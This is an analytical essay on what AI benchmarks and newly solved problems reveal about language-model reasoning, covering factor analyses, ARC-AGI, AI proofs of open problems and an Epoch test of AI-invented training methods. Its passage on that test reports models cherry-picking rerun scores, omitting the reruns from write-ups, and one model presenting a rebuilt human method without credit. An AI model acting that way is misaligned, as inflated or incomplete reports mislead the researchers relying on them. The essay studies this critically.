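Suppose that two reasoning benchmarks, A and B, correlate at 0.92 across a large group of models. This looks like excellent convergent evidence. But suppose also that each of them correlates at 0.90 with a trivia benchmark, T. The partial correlation measures how closely A and B still agree after we remove whatever T predicts about each:

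$$r_{AB \cdot T} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.81}{0.19} \approx 0.58.$$

So A and B have something in common that the trivia scores don't capture. It might be reasoning, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in A. Trivia scores predict 81% of that variation, and B accounts for about a third of the remaining 19%.

Even this 6% may have nothing to do with reasoning. One general factor with loadings of 0.959 on A and B and 0.938 on T reproduces all three correlations, since $0.959^2 \approx 0.92$ and $0.959 \times 0.938 \approx 0.90$. In that case, the partial correlation of 0.58 appears only because trivia is a slightly imprecise measure of the general factor, so controlling for trivia scores doesn't fully control for the factor.

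A second trivia benchmark, U, would help test whether one factor is enough. If U also correlates at 0.90 with A and B, the one-factor model predicts that T and U correlate at $0.938^2 \approx 0.88$. If they correlate at 0.92 instead, one factor isn't enough, and there is some evidence that reasoning and trivia scores depend on different things. The test needs many models, though, because with only 50, chance can shift a correlation of 0.9 by about 0.05 in either direction.

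### Reasoning and knowledge in real scores

Real benchmarks closely resemble this example. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose answer formats had distorted the results. They compared how the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

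Scores on benchmarks labelled "reasoning" tended to agree with one another, but they agreed about as well with scores on benchmarks labelled "knowledge". Desai and colleagues also looked at single questions. They hid a fifth of the answers to a pair of benchmarks and predicted them from the rest, first assuming that one ability lay behind both benchmarks and then that each had its own. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. If anything, the reasoning benchmarks differed more from each other than from the knowledge benchmarks.

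The method does find differences between some concepts. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it needlessly refuses harmless ones. For pairs made up of one benchmark of each kind, assuming separate abilities improved the rating by 0.062.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from their format. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that another language model grades. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label such as "reasoning" did. A high correlation between two multiple-choice reasoning tests may therefore partly reflect skill at multiple choice.

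Models may still have a separate ability to reason. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, larger and newer language models tend to be better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of concepts doesn't account for this general difference. Their results do show that these benchmark scores give no evidence of a separate reasoning ability. A better test would be to give a model extra training in reasoning and check whether its reasoning scores rise while its knowledge scores stay the same.

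### Allowing for the size of the model

Kearns tried to remove the influence of model size, the closest equivalent to age in people. He used scores from a public leaderboard for 4,395 open models, which had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores covered 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

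The average correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicts. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

Kearns then fitted factor models. An ordinary one produced a general factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks had in common and rose with model size. Kearns's own version lets size influence the abilities directly and transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve that accuracy usually follows as models grow. In this version, three smaller factors replaced the general one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion and only reflected model size.

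The thesis's other results don't support that explanation. Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without size and got almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. All three factors still rise with size.

Kearns left out each subtask in turn and predicted how the best fifth of models would score on it. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 when predicting from model size alone. The improvement over the earlier method is not statistically significant, and one subtask accounts for about 70% of it.

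None of the three factors clearly corresponds to reasoning. Kearns associates one with counting and simple parsing, another with both deduction and sarcasm, and the last with tracking a situation over several steps. Kearns chose these descriptions after the analysis, so no result could have contradicted them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) makes this criticism of exploratory models in general, because their dimensions come from the analysis and are not hypotheses that the data could reject. Kearns acknowledges the problem and recommends that researchers decide in advance which ability should influence which benchmark.

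David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had already tried that in 2024, in a study that Kearns summarises. They assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from CHC, including reasoning and reading, and looked at 591 models. No division along those lines fitted the scores acceptably, but a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation did, together with a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. So CHC, the theory that Freiesleben recommends as a starting point, has already failed one test with language models. The failure isn't conclusive, because nobody had designed those benchmarks to measure CHC abilities, and Freiesleben would advise suspecting the benchmarks first.

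### BenchMIRT

A benchmark's total score can hide differences between its questions. In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI published a method for finding them, Ai2's *BenchMIRT*. It uses item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. With two abilities, the standard formula for the probability of a right answer is

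$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - b)}}.$$

The model's abilities are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the question's difficulty is $b$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how much the question depends on each ability. If $a_1$ is zero, the first ability does not affect the model's performance on that question.

Ai2 applied the method to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

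Most benchmarks matched their intended dimension, but BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about BBQ by a different method, and a 2023 factor analysis of 29 models also supports it, so the finding is fairly secure.

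Some benchmarks turned out to measure more than one trait. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, which a safe model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Scores on the harmful requests correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless ones correlated with reasoning. On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge about subjects such as biology, models that reasoned better got lower scores, because a model gains points by refusing or failing to provide the knowledge.

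BenchMIRT is good evidence that a model's performance on the reasoning benchmarks can vary separately from how it handles harmful requests, but much weaker evidence that the "general reasoning" dimension is reasoning. The six benchmarks behind that dimension include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which require a lot of academic knowledge, so "general ability" would be just as good a name. The dimensions are unlikely to be a fluke, since they were the same on every run, but that doesn't show that the label is right. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses another statistical method, which assumes a general intelligence trait. This may improve rankings, but it means the method can't test whether the trait exists.

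### How benchmark makers support their claims

Most people who create benchmarks don't attempt this kind of analysis. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language technology, published between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was one of the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the total. These are some of the main figures:

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
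|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The figure of 53.4% is generous because it includes creators who argued only that their tasks were realistic. About two-thirds of the creators didn't compare their benchmark with similar ones, which is the comparison that matters most for convergent evidence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from data that were easy to get.

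These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same benchmark, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

The reviewers use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as an example. Its creators said that it could probe "informal reasoning ability" and that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The reviewers recommend measuring how much each problem demands of each skill. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning. That seems right, and it matches the results from the rewritten versions of GSM8K, where small models lost points partly because the sums were harder.

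### Tests made for people

Freiesleben thinks the intelligence tests that psychologists have refined over decades can guide the design of benchmarks, but warns that their validity depends partly on who takes them. A model may have seen the questions in training, and a test that catches every common human misunderstanding may miss a model's. Some exams also avoid tasks that people find tedious. AIME, the American school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* points out that success on such problems wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers.

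Abilities may also be related differently in models than in people. In people, reasoning and working memory are closely linked, but Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar problem with putting people and models on one scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

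Kearns adds that the statistics behind human tests assume a sample from a fairly stable population. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and new models replace old ones within months. Many models are also slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept only 591, partly for this reason. Kearns kept all 4,395 models with complete results, which probably provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

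Freiesleben and Kearns draw opposite conclusions. Freiesleben would start with the human theory and revise it where it fails, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will assume what they would assume about a person. Kearns would build a separate account of models' abilities from their scores. An advantage of Freiesleben's approach is that it makes predictions that can turn out wrong. But as Freiesleben accepts, revising the theory changes the meaning of "reasoning". After enough revisions, "this model reasons" might be true in the new sense but no longer justify the assumptions that were the reason for starting with the human theory.

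Human testing is also a less solid model than it may seem. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### What Hardt trusts benchmarks to do

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is sceptical about scores but thinks benchmarks have ranked models well. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away, but they put the sets online and competed on them for years, and the field still made progress.

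Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people. Rankings of models have held up better. Hardt's essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. When researchers tested the same models on other sets of images, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking mostly didn't. The ranking held even when researchers retrained the models from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size.

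A reliable ranking is useful for choosing between models or methods, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the best model reasons, since the order would be the same if none of the models did.

Hardt also thinks that language models threaten the reliability of rankings. ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, but each language model has learned from a different and largely unknown part of the web. A worse model may rank higher because its training included more practice at the task. Hardt proposes training every model on the same examples of the task before testing it.

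*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this diagnosis. Models initially ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, both sets of mathematics problems. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had practised on the task, using a method that needs no separate training examples. A low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may therefore reflect unequal practice rather than a difference in what they measure. However, the new rankings show which model does best after practice, while most users want to know what a model can do as it is.

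Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding a weak model can change the order of the leading ones. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks and loses to it on the other two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A is ahead. Now add a weaker model, C, which comes last on the three benchmarks A won and second, ahead of A, on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B is now ahead, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks has this effect on the leading models, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

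Hardt considers the most serious problem to be that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Researchers can have one model grade another, but models tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a small number of human-checked answers. But when the model being graded is at least as good as the one grading it, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of checked answers would.

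## Evidence from new problems

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had when its training ended. If no one has solved the problem before, the question writer also can't have left a clue to the answer in the wording. New problems can therefore be much better evidence of reasoning than a published benchmark, even when they yield only a single success or failure.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

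In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, the measure is an average over many tasks of

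$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, but one needed 100 times as much knowledge and practice, that one gets a hundredth of the credit. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, and no general procedure finds those lengths.

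As a practical substitute, Chollet made a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, still describes its aim as measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

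In one of the original puzzles, the first grid is black with some green squares. In the second, every black area that the green squares enclose has turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. Some green lines have gaps, so colouring everything near a green line would fail. The examples show that green squares touching only at their corners can close a loop.

Countless other rules fit the same examples, as with plus and quus. The puzzle has one right answer only because people share ideas about objects, and about inside and outside, that make one rule seem natural. A system without those ideas could fail even if it was good at drawing inferences.

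### From 5% to 87.5%, three times over

Each version of ARC-AGI was hard for the leading models when it came out:

| Version | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5%, GPT-4o (2024) | 87.5%, a preview of OpenAI's o3 (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, the best competition entry (2025) | 84.6%, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.43%, GPT-5.5 | 100%, the Tycho agent, on public demonstration games only (July 2026) |

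o3's jump in score on ARC-AGI-1 is strong evidence that it could find unfamiliar rules from a few examples. The jump is harder to judge by Chollet's measure, because OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on part of the public puzzle set, and o3 needed 172 times as much computing to score 87.5% as it did to score 75.7%. Developers can also generate any number of practice puzzles in the same format, so a model may already be familiar with the kind of task even when the individual test items are new.

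ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles than ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition, and that the main new idea was a "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and tries to improve it. The loop works well here because each puzzle includes examples that can be used to check a proposed rule. If the rule doesn't turn the first grid of each example into the second, it is wrong.

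ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal. The Decoder reported that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model tested at the launch scored below 1%. The scoring rule divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the ratio, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for that level. A model could therefore score below 1% overall and still have finished more than one game in 100.

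ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models' games. In one common failure, a model correctly worked out what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. A low score alone wouldn't distinguish this from a failure to understand the controls.

The 100% comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho, an agent built around a general model, can request code that simulates the game, test the simulation against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Another entry, Retrodict, must show that a proposed rule explains the recorded history before it takes more actions. But anyone can study the public games while designing an agent, and GPT-5.5 got its 0.43% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show how much the added software helps.

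Epoch AI, a research group, tests learning more directly by having a model play the same board game ten times. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. The test covers only one game, but it comes closer to what Chollet wanted to measure because it records improvement with practice as well as final skill.

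### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem gives a stronger guarantee of novelty than a new puzzle, if it really is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had found published solutions. The list had marked the problems as open only because Bloom didn't know of those solutions.

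A year later, AI was clearly solving open problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 of them, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700. People had solved none of these problems, so the percentage isn't comparable with an exam score, though it would look poor on a benchmark.

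### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", each with three parts. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be made true or false so that every condition is satisfied. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ combinations to try. Some algorithms take fewer steps than that, but the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$.

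OpenAI's model found an algorithm for which no such $c$ exists. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

$$2^{O\left(n \,\log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The fraction that multiplies $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any $c$, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant hidden in the $O$, the fraction is 0.75 when $n$ is $2^{64}$ and still 0.5 when $n$ is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$.

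The refutation has been proved and checked by machine. OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer program can check every step, and Anthropic has its own refutation in Lean. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement.

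Stored answers can't explain this, because no solution was known. Many published results assumed the hypothesis, so a model that repeated the prevailing view would have treated it as true. No set of test items could have established that the algorithm improves on exhaustive search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that a computer could hold. Only the proof shows the improvement, because it covers inputs of all sizes.

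Lean also removes most of the worry about faulty scoring. The tests in SWE-bench Verified could reject a good fix or accept a bad one, but Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows. It can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, so a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found that it expresses that result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

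A proof can be correct before anyone fully understands it. The website hosting Anthropic's paper lists the level of human understanding as "some parts", and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's own manuscripts "a form of raw research data". Readers who can't yet follow an argument may still know that it is valid, but they can't easily tell whether it contains a new idea or a long series of routine steps.

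### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's system proved that it can, and a Lean version of the proof passed the checker. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

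The Clay Institute's wording allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. The proof meets the official description, but many mathematicians also wanted to know what happens without a force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove that the flow can break down in that case too.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. After hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, researchers set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet.

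Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a flow. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents succeeded 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

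The agents found the proof, but people chose the problem, saw that the Euler result was promising, and decided where to put the computing power. Anthropic says its 3-SAT algorithm was discovered with "no human input", but that wouldn't be an accurate description of this result.

### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

Rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations. According to Live Science's September 2026 report, *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic.

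OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release. It says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks more generally how likely it is that someone's partial solution to a Millennium problem, developed using ChatGPT, will help a later model solve the problem for somebody else first.

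This would be partial contamination that no search of the published literature could detect. By OpenAI's account, Buckmaster and Alpöge had by then solved the Euler problem with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents solved it without one and then solved Navier–Stokes with one. A model that had learned the mathematicians' approach would still have had to deal with viscosity to solve Navier–Stokes. So if Buckmaster is right, the model would deserve less credit for the idea behind the proof, but it still can't have simply recalled the finished proof.

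The rumour may also have helped, even without revealing the method. Someone who knows that a problem has been solved has reason to keep trying after many failed attempts.

### How much the search explains

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, over 9,000 times as many as Claude wrote to find its 3-SAT algorithm, so the system may have succeeded by trying a huge number of things.

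The agents can't have found the proofs by blind trial and error. If a proof depends on 100 decisions with ten options each, there are $10^{100}$ combinations, and the agents wrote only about $10^{11}$ tokens. They must have been able to tell promising directions from hopeless ones long before a proof was complete.

But a large search can succeed even if each attempt is very unlikely to. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one in 10,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

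$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

A single agent would fail 9,999 times out of 10,000, so it would score almost zero on an ordinary benchmark with one attempt per item. The real agents shared their results, so their chances of success weren't independent, but one agent working alone would still be unreliable. By Harding and Sharadin's standard of reliable success, the 10,000 agents together may have had the capability to solve problems like this one while none had it alone.

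Scale is a much weaker explanation for the 3-SAT result. Fourteen million tokens is about as much text as 100 novels, which is little for a company, though a lot for a person. The count leaves out whatever the model wrote on other problems it failed to solve.

People also search for solutions by trial and error. A mathematician may spend years on approaches that fail, and thousands of mathematicians have tried the famous problems. Nobody concludes that the one who succeeds wasn't reasoning. But we know from other evidence that the mathematician can reason, whereas the solution is supposed to be the evidence that the model can.

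### New results from known methods

Another doubt is that the models only recombine what people already knew. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used known tools that apparently nobody had applied to this question. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician." The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

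Some famous problems may therefore have been easier than their reputation suggested. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects more such cases. He told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is considered hard. If so, judging a problem by the decades it stayed open overstates how much reasoning its solution required.

However, a model that uses known methods may still be reasoning. Every deduction combines things that the reasoner already accepts. Someone who sees that two theorems from different fields together settle a question, and writes out a valid argument, has reasoned even if both theorems were already known. Recombination would count against reasoning only if the model could not tell which combinations were likely to work, and there are too many possible combinations for it to have succeeded that way.

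*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that the models produce new knowledge and don't only recombine existing knowledge. It compares training with automatically checked rewards to natural selection, since both produce variations blindly and keep the ones that succeed. Even if the knowledge is new, the model may not have reasoned to reach it, just as natural selection produced the eye without reasoning about optics.

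Fortnow thinks known methods will run out. The P versus NP problem asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that settling it will take techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. In December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) again told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he failed to imagine it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

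Solutions to hundreds of problems in different branches of mathematics are very strong evidence of the flexible success in new situations that Buckner's lower bound requires. Like other right answers, these solutions can't show whether a model meets the stricter conditions of Boghossian or of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum.

### Inventing a training method

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced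 that method.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. Epoch's estimate fell to 15% after it accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from rerunning the same experiment. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2% of the human method's gain, according to Owen's full report.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Both models acknowledged this in their notes. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its reruns.

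Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. It never mentioned that method, although it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. Someone who looked only at the score might have credited Astra with an invention. Astra still didn't match the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper.

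These failures are good evidence that the models had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying out research. They are weaker evidence of a difference between mathematics and other fields, because Epoch used a single target and OpenAI's system also failed on more than 90% of its mathematical problems. The models are also being compared with a human success. Researchers publish the methods that work, and most people who tried to beat a strong baseline with the same computing budget would presumably fail too.

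### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to have more influence on the pace of its effects.

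There are good reasons to expect such a gap. When a computer can check an answer, developers can reward a model for millions of right answers during training. After training, a system can make thousands of attempts at a problem and use the same check to keep one that works. Neither method is available for business plans or historical arguments, because no program can reliably pick out the good ones.

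Epoch's invention test suggests that the time a check takes and its precision also matter. The task could be checked with a numerical score, but each check required a long training run and gave a noisy result. The long runs limited the number of attempts, and the noise allowed the models to mistake luck for progress or present it as progress. Lean, by contrast, definitively accepts or rejects a proof, and an invalid proof fails however many times it is submitted.

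High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work on less tidy tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

The gap between models' performance in mathematics and in other work is a reason not to infer good judgement in business or politics from a proof, however difficult the theorem. It doesn't show that models reason only in mathematics. An employee also needs to know what colleagues expect and when to ask a question, and may reason well but lack that knowledge.

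### Using up the open problems

Some researchers now use open problems as a benchmark. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of them, graded by how significant mathematicians think a solution would be. It cites the earlier successes as an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematics. Unlike a list of successes, a fixed collection also records the failures.

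Each problem can serve this purpose only until someone publishes a solution, which later models may remember.

Competition among AI companies to solve open problems can also harm mathematics. The day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Tao pointed out that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, which Tao thinks could do the field serious long-term damage. Secrecy would also make AI solutions harder to interpret, since outsiders couldn't tell whether an idea in a solution was new or someone had already had it and not shared it.
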